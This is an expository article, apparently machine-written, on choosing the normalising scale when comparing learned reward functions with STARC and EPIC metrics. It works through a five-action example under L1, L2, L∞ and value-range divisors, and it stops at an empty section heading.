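# Choosing the scale for normalised reward functions

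## Why a reward still needs a scale after shaping is removed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each thing that can happen. This function is easy to write down for a board game but not for most real tasks, so researchers often train a separate program to infer it from human demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. They then need a way to measure how far the inferred function is from the true one.

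The usual way to check an inferred reward is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that, if the agent behaves badly, the fault may lie in either the reward or the training. A distance computed directly from two reward functions needs no training run, but to be useful it has to ignore differences, however large, that don't affect which behaviour is better. Known methods remove the differences that consist of added terms. The remaining difference is a positive factor, in effect the reward's unit, and choosing a unit is harder than it looks.

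### Policies and their values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ once an agent takes action a in state s, a start distribution over states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A transition is a triple (s, a, s′), and a reward function R gives each transition a number. A policy is a rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. The policy value J is the expected discounted sum of rewards that a policy collects from the start distribution:

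J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …]

Policies with a higher J are better, so every reward function puts all the policies of a given process in order.

The smallest interesting case has a single state and five actions, each of which leads back to the same state. A reward function is then just a list of five numbers. Take these three:

A = (5, 0, 0, 0, 0)
B = (8, 0, 4, 4, 4)
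C = (7, 4, 0, 4, 0)

A policy is a set of five probabilities, and its value is the average reward per step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Under A, only the probability of action one matters, since the other four actions are equally worthless. Under B, action one is also best, but action two is worse than the remaining three. Under C, action one is again best, and the other four are split into a better pair and a worse pair.

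All three rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to take action one every time, so an agent trained to perfection on any of them would behave identically. How each reward ranks the other policies still matters. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three places, with a learned reward that ranks the user's favourite correctly but swaps the other two. The agent behaves well until the favourite becomes unreachable, and then it heads for the place the user likes least. Training can also stop short of the optimum, and then the order among mediocre policies determines whether a given step of training was an improvement.

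### What the ranking leaves open

Three kinds of change to a reward function leave the order of policies as it was.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition, where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Engineers use it to speed up learning. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for instance, the potential is an estimate of how close a state is to the goal, so the agent gets hints along the way in a task that would otherwise pay out only at the end. The hints are harmless because they cancel. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) from one step meets the −Φ(s) of the next, and over an infinite path all that survives is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the path began and not on what the agent did. Every policy's value therefore moves by the same amount. (If episodes end after finitely many steps,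 a leftover term depends on the final state, so the potential of terminal states must be zero.)

S′-redistribution changes how reward is spread over next states while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 4 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 6, and J depends only on the average. Transitions that never occur can have any reward. Unlike shaping, S′-redistribution depends on the transition function. If the two states were not equally likely, the two pairs of rewards would have different averages.

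Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a number greater than zero. This multiplies every policy's value by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies of a process alike exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.

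The argument is worth following, because the scale factor turns up in it by itself. For a given policy, write down how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This list of visit counts is a vector, and J is the dot product of that vector with the vector of expected rewards. So J is a linear function on the set of all visit-count vectors. Two linear functions that put every point of this set in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant:

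J₁ = a·J₂ + b, with a > 0

Positive scaling accounts for the factor a. Shaping accounts for the constant b, because a potential of −b in the start states and zero elsewhere raises every policy's value by b. The remaining case is pairs of rewards with identical J. Counting dimensions shows that these differ only by S′-redistribution and shaping with a potential that averages zero over the start distribution. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two rewards order policies the same way for one start distribution, they do so for every start distribution.

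The five-action case has only one next state, so there is nothing to redistribute. The potential is a single number k, and shaping with it adds the constant γk − k to every reward. Two lists of five numbers therefore rank policies alike exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The same rule applies in economics to utility functions over lotteries, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to explain its method.

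### Why plain distance fails

Skalse and colleagues give two reasons why it is inadequate to compare two reward functions by treating them as vectors and taking the straight-line distance between them (the square root of the sum of squared differences).

R and 100R rank policies identically, but the distance between them can be arbitrarily large. For example, the distance from A to 100A is 495. For a tiny ε, εR and −εR are almost the same vector, but they rank policies in opposite orders. With ε = 0.001, the distance between 0.001A and −0.001A is only 0.01, yet an agent trained on the first learns always to take action one, while an agent trained on the second learns never to take it. Multiplying a reward by a negative number gives a reversed reward. This reverses the ranking of policies unless the reward is flat, meaning that every policy has the same value under it.

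It is tempting to think that the added terms do most of the damage and that plain distance would be serviceable once they were gone. The example shows otherwise. On the raw numbers, the distance from A to B is about 7.55 and from A to C it is 6, so C looks closer. Now remove the additive freedom by subtracting from each list its own mean:

| Reward | Raw | Mean | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
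| B | (8, 0, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | (4, −4, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | (7, 4, 0, 4, 0) | 3 | (4, 1, −3, 1, −3) |

After centring, A is about 3.46 from B and 4 from C, so B is now closer. But 2B, which is B written in units half as large, ranks policies exactly as B does, and its centred version (8, −8, 0, 0, 0) is about 8.25 from A. Replacing B with 2B therefore makes C closer again, even though the preferences are the same. We can't say which reward is closer to A until we fix the scale.

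### Canonicalise, divide, measure

Fixing the scale requires a measure of size, and norms are the natural candidates. A norm n assigns each vector a number that is never negative and is zero only for the zero vector. Multiplying a vector by k multiplies its norm by |k|, and n(v + w) is at most n(v) + n(w), which is called the triangle inequality. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry.

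Skalse and colleagues build their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, a family of distances, from a canonicalisation, a norm and a final distance.

The canonicalisation function c removes differences between rewards that come from shaping and S′-redistribution. It maps each reward R to a canonical reward c(R), and two rewards have the same canonical reward exactly when they differ only by those two changes. The function must also be linear, and c(R) must differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so that it ranks policies as R does.

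Next comes the divisor, some norm n of the canonical reward:

s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R))

The result, s(R), is the normalised reward. If c(R) is zero everywhere, its norm is also zero, so it is left undivided. By the second property of a norm, multiplying a reward by a factor multiplies its norm by the factor's absolute value. Replacing R by 100R therefore multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, while replacing R by −R changes only the sign of the top. The division thus removes any positive factor but keeps a change of sign.

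The last step is to measure the distance m between the two normalised rewards: d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)). This distance can be any norm of their difference, not necessarily the norm used as the divisor. Skalse and colleagues also allow some distances that don't come from a norm, such as the angle between the two vectors.

There are several ways to carry out the canonicalisation. One of them, which Skalse and colleagues call Value-Adjusted Levelling, picks a fixed policy π and uses its own expected future reward Vπ as the potential:

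c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)]

Taking the expectation over next states S′ removes differences due to redistribution. For A, suppose π chooses among the five actions at random and γ is 0.9. The average reward is 1 per step, so Vπ is 10. The reward for action one becomes 5 − 10 + 9 = 4, and the reward for each of the others becomes 0 − 10 + 9 = −1. These values are the centred version of A in the table. With a single state, choosing the equivalent reward with the smallest L2 norm gives the same list. So does the older method of Gleave and colleagues, if it weights the five actions equally.

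These methods differ when there is more than one state. The Gleave method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, so that its distance does not depend on the transition function. It then handles scale by taking the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen distribution over transitions that determines how much each transition counts.

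In economics and in inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of rewards from observed behaviour), "reward normalisation" often means fixing the additive part of a reward but not its scale. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) collects the usual versions, which set the reward of some reference action to zero or make the rewards in each state sum to zero. The centred lists in the table are already normalised in this sense, but in the sense that matters for comparing rewards they are only canonical, because their scale has not been fixed.

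The raw rewards in the example form a five-dimensional space. Centring removes one dimension, the direction in which all five numbers increase equally, and leaves the four-dimensional space of lists that sum to zero. Dividing by n then moves every non-zero point along its ray from the origin until its norm is 1. With the L2 norm the points land on a sphere, and with L1 or L∞ they land on a surface with corners and flat faces. Division doesn't change a reward's direction, but the choice of divisor determines how far along its ray each reward ends up, and therefore how far apart two rewards are.

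### What the distance should predict

A distance between rewards is useful only if it is informative about consequences. Skalse and colleagues focus on regret. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward and that someone optimising R₂ replaces policy π₁ with policy π₂, which does at least as well under R₂, so J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The regret is the resulting loss under the true reward, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂).

The largest loss under R₁ from any change of policy that does not lower the value under R₂ depends on the units of R₁, so it needs a scale of its own. The natural scale is R₁'s value range, max J₁ − min J₁, which is the gap in value between the best policy and the worst. Worst-case regret is the loss divided by this range. It runs from 0 to 1, as Skalse points out in *STARC* (2025), a short summary of the paper of the same name. The value range can also serve as the divisor n.

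The definition covers all pairs of policies, not just the optimal ones, and this matters in the example. A and C have the same optimal policy, so the regret would be zero if we considered only the change from A's optimal policy to C's. But suppose an agent chooses action one half the time and action three the other half, and training on C moves it to action two every time. The average reward per step rises from 3.5 to 4 under C but falls from 2.5 to 0 under A, which is half the largest possible loss under A.

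Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite processes, every STARC metric d gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. There are positive constants U and L, which depend on the process and the metric but not on the rewards, such that worst-case regret is at most U·d(R₁, R₂) and at least L·d(R₁, R₂), provided R₁ is not flat. A small distance therefore guarantees small regret, and a large distance means that some change of policy causes large regret. It also follows that any two STARC metrics are each at most a constant multiple of the other.

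For some purposes, the choice of divisor doesn't matter. The same pairs of rewards are at distance zero under every STARC metric, and a sequence of learned rewards that converges to the true reward under one of these metrics converges under all of them. But distances under two STARC metrics are only guaranteed to match up to constant factors, which can be far from 1. Two metrics can therefore rank the same imperfect rewards differently, which matters when choosing between two learned reward functions.

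Whether B or C is closer to A depends on the divisor. Both give A's best action the highest reward, but they distinguish among the other four actions in ways A does not. B lowers the reward for one of those actions by a large amount, while C lowers the reward for two of them by a smaller amount.

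## Dividing by the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the largest absolute value

For a reward written as a list v of N numbers, the three norms are:

L1(v) = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_N|
L2(v) = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)
L∞(v) = the largest of |v₁|, |v₂|, …, |v_N|

The L1 norm, the L2 norm and the largest absolute value all belong to the family of Lp norms. An Lp norm raises each absolute value to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2. As p grows, the largest absolute value accounts for more of the sum, and the norm approaches that value.

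The centred rewards of the five-action example have these sizes:

| Reward | Centred | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 8 | 4.47 | 4 |
| B | (4, −4, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 5.66 | 4 |
| C | (4, 1, −3, 1, −3) | 12 | 6 | 4 |

Because each centred list sums to zero, its norms measure spread. The L1 norm is five times the average distance from the mean, the L2 norm is √5 times the standard deviation, and the L∞ norm is the largest distance from the mean. The factors 5 and √5 are the same for every reward, so they don't affect which of two rewards is closer to a third.

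The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors whose norm is at most 1, and normalised rewards lie on its surface. In three dimensions, the L1 ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a round ball, and the L∞ ball is a cube. Centred rewards lie in the slice of each ball where the entries sum to zero. With five actions, each corner of the L1 slice has one entry of ½, one of −½ and three of 0. B divided by its L1 norm is one of these corners, (½, −½, 0, 0, 0). Each corner of the L∞ slice has two entries of 1, two of −1 and one of 0. So the L1 surface is furthest from the origin at rewards concentrated on two actions, and the L∞ surface is furthest at rewards spread over nearly all actions.

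### Which reward is closer to A

With the same norm as divisor and as distance, the normalised rewards and their distances from A are:

| Norm | A | B | C | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.5, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125) | (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0) | (0.333, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| L2 | (0.894, −0.224, −0.224, −0.224, −0.224) | (0.707, −0.707, 0, 0, 0) | (0.667, 0.167, −0.5, 0.167, −0.5) | 0.647 | 0.714 |
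| L∞ | (1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

B is closer under L1 and L2, but C is closer under L∞.

The L∞ row shows why most clearly. All three centred rewards have a largest absolute value of 4, so the division scales them by the same factor and only the choice of distance can matter. Before division, A minus B is (0, 3, −1, −1, −1) and A minus C is (0, −2, 2, −2, 2). B differs from A by 3 in one entry and by 1 in three others, while C differs from A by 2 in four entries. L1 adds up the sizes of these differences, which gives 6 for B and 8 for C, so B is closer to A. L∞ takes only the largest, which gives 3 for B and 2 for C, so C is closer.

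L1 distance is also easy to interpret. After division by the L1 norm, the absolute values in each list sum to 1, so the distance between two lists is 2 minus twice their overlap. The overlap is the sum of the smaller absolute values for the actions where both lists have the same sign. A and B overlap by 0.5 on action one and 0.125 on action two, for a total of 0.625 and a distance of 0.75. A and C overlap by 0.333 on action one and 0.125 on each of actions three and five, for a total of 0.583 and a distance of 0.833.

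Using different norms as divisor and distance separates their effects. Each cell below gives the distance from A to B and then from A to C:

| Divisor | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.750, 0.833 | 0.433, 0.382 | 0.375, 0.208 |
| L2 | 1.342, 1.561 | 0.647, 0.714 | 0.484, 0.390 |
| L∞ | 1.500, 2.000 | 0.866, 1.000 | 0.750, 0.500 |

In this example, B is always closer to A in L1 distance and C is always closer in L∞ distance, whatever the divisor. In L2 distance, C is closer after dividing by the L1 norm, but B is closer after dividing by the L2 or L∞ norm. Dividing by the L1 norm puts C closer because it leaves the rewards with different L2 lengths (0.56 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.50 for C). Part of the L2 distance from A to B then comes from the difference in length, which depends on how concentrated each reward is and has little to do with its direction.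 Measured by angle, B is closer to A (38 degrees, against 42 for C). Using the same norm for the divisor and the distance avoids this problem, because every normalised reward then has length 1 in that norm.

To see which answer is right, we can work out worst-case regret, which the distance is supposed to predict, by hand for rewards this small. Under A, only the probability of action one matters. An agent that splits its time equally between actions one and two averages 4 under B. Taking action three every time also averages 4, so the switch makes no difference under B but loses half of A's value range. With C, the worst case starts from an agent that takes action one 4/7 of the time and action three otherwise. It averages 4 under C, as does taking action two every time, and the switch loses 4/7 of A's range. These are the largest losses possible without lowering the average under B or C,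 respectively. Worst-case regret is therefore 0.50 for B and 0.57 for C, which agrees with L1 and L2 and disagrees with L∞. The two numbers are the same if B or C is the true reward and A the learned one. One example is weak evidence, and Skalse and colleagues measured correlations with regret across thousands of random reward pairs.

L∞ does have a theoretical point in its favour. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every policy π,

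|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ L∞(R₁ − R₂)/(1 − γ)

At each step the two rewards differ by at most the L∞ distance, and the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most the L∞ distance divided by 1 − γ. If the values differ by at most u for each of two policies, a switch between them that doesn't reduce value under R₂ can reduce it by at most 2u under R₁. After division by their L∞ norms, A and C differ by at most 0.5 per step, so a switch loses at most 1 per step. The normalised A ranges from −0.25 to 1, a width of 1.25, so worst-case regret is at most 80%. The true figure is 57%. For B the same calculation gives 120%, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 100%, and the true figure is 50%. A smaller L∞ distance therefore gives a better guarantee, but the reward with the better guarantee can still have more regret.

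### One wrong number changes every entry

Suppose an error raises C's first raw reward from 7 to 17. The mean rises from 3 to 5, and the centred reward becomes (12, −1, −5, −1, −5). Only one number was wrong, yet all five entries have moved, and division moves them again:

| Divisor | Size | Actions two and four | Actions three and five | Gap between the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12 → 24 | 0.083 → −0.042 | −0.25 → −0.208 | 0.333 → 0.167 |
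| L2 | 6 → 14 | 0.167 → −0.071 | −0.5 → −0.357 | 0.667 → 0.286 |
| L∞ | 4 → 12 | 0.25 → −0.083 | −0.75 → −0.417 | 1 → 0.333 |

The last column shows the effect of the divisor alone. C scores actions two and four higher than actions three and five by 4 units, and centring doesn't change that gap. Dividing by the L1 norm shrinks it to 50% of its former size, the L2 norm to 43% and the L∞ norm to 33%.

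Dividing by the L∞ norm also makes the error show up in the wrong entries. Action one, where the error is, has the largest absolute value both before and after the error, so its normalised reward is 1 both times. The other four entries are correct, but each moves by a third after normalisation.

The shrinking is reasonable if action one really is worth 17, because the differences among the other actions then matter less to an agent that can take it. They also matter less to the comparison with A. As C's first reward grows, C's direction approaches A's. With that reward at 17, the distances from A fall to 0.333, 0.289 and 0.167 under L1, L2 and L∞, and worst-case regret falls from 4/7 to 4/17. The shrinking does harm when C is the true reward and the 17 is a mistake in a learned reward, because the mistake then hides how well the learned reward does on the other actions.

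In a larger process, a single large entry changes the three divisors by very different amounts. If a canonical reward has 4,096 entries, all of size 1, and one of them grows to 100, L1 rises from 4,096 to 4,195, L2 from 64 to about 119 and L∞ from 1 to 100. The other entries keep 98% of their normalised size under L1, 54% under L2 and 1% under L∞.

Canonicalisation, on the other hand, spreads much less of the error in a large process than it does in the example, where each of the other actions receives a fifth of it. Gleave and colleagues calculate the spread for EPIC. If an error of size λ occurs at the transition (x, u, x′), the correction that EPIC adds to any transition changes by at most

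λ · (1 + γ·P(x)) · P(u) · P(x′)

where P is the probability of each state or action in the distributions EPIC averages over. For 32 states and 4 actions, all equally likely, and γ = 0.95, this is about 0.8% of the error. The divisor is then the main route by which one bad number affects the rest.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse goal reward is nonzero at a few transitions and zero everywhere else. A is a small example. If one of N actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the centred reward has an L1 norm of 2(1 − 1/N), an L2 norm of √(1 − 1/N) and an L∞ norm of 1 − 1/N. For large N these are close to 2, 1 and 1. Whichever norm we use, the divisor is essentially set by the size of the goal reward. An error in that size is harmless if every other reward is exactly zero, because it only changes the unit.

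However, learned rewards are rarely exactly zero anywhere. Suppose that a canonical reward has 4,096 entries, with 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and that a learned version has the goal right but has +0.01 or −0.01 at every other entry. If we divide each reward by its norm and use the same norm to measure the distance between them, that distance can be at most 2. Here it is 1.95 under L1, 0.56 under L2 and 0.01 under L∞. The L1 distance is close to the maximum because thousands of tiny errors add up to about 41, far more than the goal reward of 1. These errors affect policy values much less than the L1 distance suggests. With γ = 0.95, the bound on policy values shows that no policy's value is off by more than 0.2.

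Dense rewards have many entries of similar size. Their L1 norm grows in proportion to the number of entries and their L2 norm in proportion to its square root, while their L∞ norm need not grow at all. One outlier therefore barely affects the L1 divisor but can entirely determine the L∞ divisor. On this basis, L1 is better for dense rewards with an occasional large error, and L∞ is better for sparse rewards with small errors everywhere. L2 is not the worst of the three in either case, which is a modest argument for using it when we don't know what kind of error to expect.

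Whether a reward is sparse or dense has to be judged from its canonical form, because the raw values can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a three-by-three grid, one that looks sparse and one that looks dense. The second is a rescaled and shaped copy of the first, so the EPIC distance between them is zero.

### Why EPIC's correlation is a division by L2

EPIC measures the difference between two canonical rewards by their Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their Pearson correlation. The distance runs from 0 to 1. Computing it implicitly divides each canonical reward by its L2 norm, provided that both have mean zero under the coverage distribution.

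To see this, draw a transition at random from the coverage distribution, and let X and Y be the two canonical rewards for it. When both means are zero, the correlation is

ρ = E[XY] / (√E[X²] · √E[Y²])

The quantity √E[X²] is an L2 norm in which each squared entry counts in proportion to the probability of its transition. Let x be X divided by √E[X²], and let y be Y divided by √E[Y²]. These are the L2-normalised rewards, so E[x²] and E[y²] both equal 1, and E[xy] equals ρ. Therefore

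E[(x − y)²] = E[x²] − 2E[xy] + E[y²] = 2 − 2ρ

The L2 distance between x and y is the square root of this, √(2 − 2ρ). Half of it is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is the Pearson distance.

In the example, with all five actions equally likely, A's correlation is 0.791 with B and 0.745 with C. The Pearson distances are 0.324 and 0.357, half the L2 distances of 0.647 and 0.714. B is therefore also closer to A than C is under EPIC.

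Skalse and colleagues prove the identity with the law of cosines, and write that the EPIC paper, by Gleave and colleagues, asserts it without proof. That is a little ungenerous, because the EPIC paper includes essentially the same calculation in its proof that the Pearson distance obeys the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues first standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so their version holds whatever the means are.

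Without that subtraction, the two methods can disagree unless the rewards already have mean zero. The raw versions of A, B and C have means 1, 4 and 3. Their Pearson distances from A are still 0.324 for B and 0.357 for C, because correlation ignores an added constant. But half the L2 distance from A, after L2-normalising the raw rewards, is 0.349 for B and 0.333 for C, which makes C closer to A than B is.

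EPIC's canonical rewards have mean zero if the coverage distribution draws the state, the action and the next state independently, from the same distributions that the canonicalisation averages over. Gleave and colleagues also allow other coverage distributions, and in most of their experiments they use transitions from runs of a policy, where the next state depends on the state. The identity can then fail. Skalse and colleagues fix this by subtracting the canonical reward's mean under the coverage distribution. The result is still a valid canonical reward, because subtracting a constant is a form of shaping.

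Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, keep the correlation but change what goes into it. EPIC's canonicalisation averages rewards over independently drawn pairs of states, many of which could never follow one another. A learned reward is unreliable on such transitions because its training data contain nothing like them. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. Their method, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states instead:

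c(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a next state drawn from the model after s, and S″ is one drawn after s′. The last term still pairs S′ with S″, which need not follow it, but Wulfe and colleagues report that learned rewards are fairly insensitive to this.

DARD scales rewards the same way as EPIC, because both use the Pearson correlation, which divides by the standard deviation. But DARD's transformed reward may not have mean zero, so its standard deviation may not equal its L2 norm, and Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether DARD can be written in terms of norms. Their more serious objection is that the last term of the transformation depends on s and s′ jointly, which potential shaping never does, so the transformed reward might not rank policies as the original does. This problem doesn't arise with a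 single state, where the formula reduces to subtracting the mean and DARD gives 0.324 and 0.357, as EPIC does.

### Weighted norms

EPIC uses a weighted L2 norm, which multiplies each entry by a fixed weight before applying the ordinary L2 norm. The weights are the square roots of the coverage probabilities. If all transitions are equally likely, the weights are equal and cancel in the division, which is why the example gives exactly half of the ordinary L2 distance.

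Unequal weights can change which of B and C is closer to A. Suppose the coverage distribution comes from a policy that never takes action two and takes the others equally often. On the remaining actions B is (8, 4, 4, 4), which matches A's ranking exactly, so the Pearson distance from A to B is 0, while the distance to C is 0.289. If the policy instead never takes actions three and five, C becomes (7, 4, 4) and is at distance 0 from A, while B is at 0.259. A transition with zero weight has no effect on the comparison. The weighted size is then no longer a norm on all rewards, since a non-zero reward can have size zero.

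Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this. It matches the true reward of a maze task except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. With transitions from a policy that moves at random, the EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward is 0.017. With transitions from an expert policy, it is 0.00005, because the expert never goes near that state. With a mixture of the two, it is 0.397. This largest distance best reflects the effect of training on Mirage. Agents trained on it scored −30.4 on average in the maze, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. It is therefore better to cover plausible transitions broadly, including those that a good policy would avoid.

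Skalse and colleagues also test weights of another kind, the transition probabilities:

Lp,τ(R) = (Σ τ(s, a, s′) · |R(s, a, s′)|^p)^(1/p)

where τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Impossible transitions get no weight and rare ones get little. This is useful for canonical rewards that still depend on the next state, as EPIC's do. For L1 and L2, it makes no difference after Value-Adjusted Levelling, which gives each state and action the same reward for every next state. The probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so with 32 states the weighted sum is always exactly 1/32 of the unweighted one, and a constant factor like that can't change how rewards compare. In their experiments, the weighted and unweighted versions duly have the same correlations with regret.

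### How far apart the norms can be

For any list of N numbers,

L∞(v) ≤ L2(v) ≤ L1(v) ≤ √N · L2(v) ≤ N · L∞(v)

For a list of N numbers, the L2 norm is at most the L1 norm, because squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus non-negative cross terms. The L1 norm is at most √N times the L2 norm by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the L2 norm is at most √N times the L∞ norm because no entry exceeds the L∞ norm in absolute value. At one extreme, all three norms are equal when the list has a single non-zero entry. At the other, a list whose entries are all 1 or −1 has an L1 norm of N, an L2 norm of √N and an L∞ norm of 1.

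A process with 32 states and 4 actions, the size that Skalse and colleagues use in their experiments, has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions. The L1 norm of a reward function on this process can therefore be up to 64 times its L2 norm and up to 4,096 times its largest absolute value.

These inequalities underlie the result that any two STARC metrics agree up to a constant factor, and they show how weak that result can be in practice. Suppose one metric uses L∞ for both steps and another uses L1 for both. By the triangle inequality, the L1 version is at most 2N times the L∞ version, which is 8,192 times for 4,096 transitions. Since the L1 version can never exceed 2, this bound is uninformative unless the L∞ distance is below 1/4,096. In the example of the noisy goal reward, the L1 distance of 1.95 is about 195 times the L∞ distance of 0.01.

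In the worst case, the choice of norm matters less after Value-Adjusted Levelling. Switching norms affects comparisons between rewards only if the ratio between the two norms varies across rewards, because a constant ratio cancels. Each of the 128 state-action pairs contributes 32 identical entries, so the ratio of L1 to L∞ varies by at most a factor of 128, and the ratio of L1 to L2 by at most a factor of about 11. Variation of this size is still enough to reorder two learned rewards of similar quality.

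### Reasons for choosing a norm

Skalse and colleagues say that the best choice may depend on how easy a norm is to compute, how easy it is to use in proofs and how well it tracks regret. These criteria can favour different norms, and which matters most depends on the purpose of the measurement.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that tries to infer an agent's reward by watching it while it is still learning. They measure the program's error in both L2 and L∞, added up over time. They prove that, whatever method the program uses, there is some agent whose average shortfall against the best action shrinks to zero but for which the program's total error grows in proportion to the length of the observation. They prove this for L2 and then for L∞ by the same kind of argument. With a fixed number of actions, the norm inequalities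 would lead us to expect the same result in both, since two norms that differ by a bounded factor must grow at the same rate. A theorem about growth can therefore use whichever norm is convenient, but the choice matters when deciding between B and C.

They also don't divide by a norm. Their normalisation fixes the sum of the rewards but not their size. This makes sense where they use it, because the agent there eventually chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how reliably it picks better actions. If β is 1, an agent with reward A takes action one about 148 times as often as any other given action, and an agent with reward 2A does so about 22,000 times as often. The two rewards rank policies identically but produce different behaviour, so anyone who knows β can infer the scale from the behaviour. A divisor is needed only when the data don't determine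 the scale.

L2 has an advantage in the canonicalisation step. Many equivalent rewards could serve as the canonical one, and a natural choice is the one with the smallest norm. Skalse and colleagues call such a canonicalisation minimal and show that it leads to tighter regret bounds. They prove that it always exists and is unique for L2, weighted or not. They left it out of their experiments because it takes a lot of computation.

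The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a canonical reward all depend on which canonical reward we pick. The centred lists come from Value-Adjusted Levelling with a policy that chooses actions at random. We could just as legitimately use a policy that always takes action two, which means subtracting the reward of action two from every entry. A then becomes (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), B becomes (8, 0, 4, 4, 4) and C becomes (3, 0, −4, 0, −4). Under L∞, the distance from A is now 0.5 for B and 1 for C, so B is closer, whereas C was closer with the centred lists. If the policy always takes action three, C is closer again under both L∞ (0.57 against 1) and L2 (0.67 against 0.77). Under L1, B is closer whichever of the five actions the policy always takes, but its distance from A varies from 0.3 to 1.2 depending on the action.

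With L∞, we could subtract the constant that makes the largest absolute value as small as possible. That constant is the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards, and subtracting it from A gives (2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5). This rule isn't linear, because the midpoint of a sum of two rewards is not generally the sum of their midpoints, so it can't serve as a canonicalisation function. But the largest absolute value after subtraction is half the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, which is the same for all equivalent rewards. In a process with one state, this half-difference is a fixed multiple of the value range.

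## Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst policy

The fourth divisor is the value range, the same gap that sets the scale for worst-case regret:

n(R) = max J(π) − min J(π)

In the five-action example, the best policy always takes the action with the highest reward and the worst always takes the one with the lowest. The value range is therefore the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Every reward has the same factor 1/(1 − γ), so we can leave it out and work with averages per step. The value range is then 5 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, and division gives:

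A: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
B: (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
C: (1, 0.571, 0, 0.571, 0)

Under each normalised reward, the best policy earns exactly 1 more per step than the worst.

### Why it is a norm

Skalse and colleagues prove that the value range is a norm on canonical rewards. The value range is never negative, because the best policy is at least as good as the worst. Multiplying a reward by k multiplies the values of the best and worst policies by k. If k is negative, the two policies also swap places, so the value range is multiplied by |k| in either case.

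The triangle inequality holds because no policy can earn more under R₁ + R₂ than the sum of the best values under R₁ and R₂, or less than the sum of the worst values. For instance, B + C is (15, 4, 4, 8, 4), which has a range of 11, while the separate ranges add up to 15. The range of B + C is smaller because no action is worst under both B and C. Action two is worst under B, and actions three and five are worst under C.

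The remaining property, that only the zero vector has size zero, fails for rewards in general, because every flat reward, such as (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), has a value range of zero. The property does hold for canonical rewards. Suppose a canonical reward R has a value range of zero. Then R ranks all policies equally, as the zero reward does, so the two can differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Scaling the zero reward does nothing, which leaves shaping and S′-redistribution. A canonicalisation function maps any two rewards that differ only in these two ways to the same result. It maps the zero reward to itself because it is linear, and R to itself because R is already canonical, so R is zero.

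### The same gap for every representative

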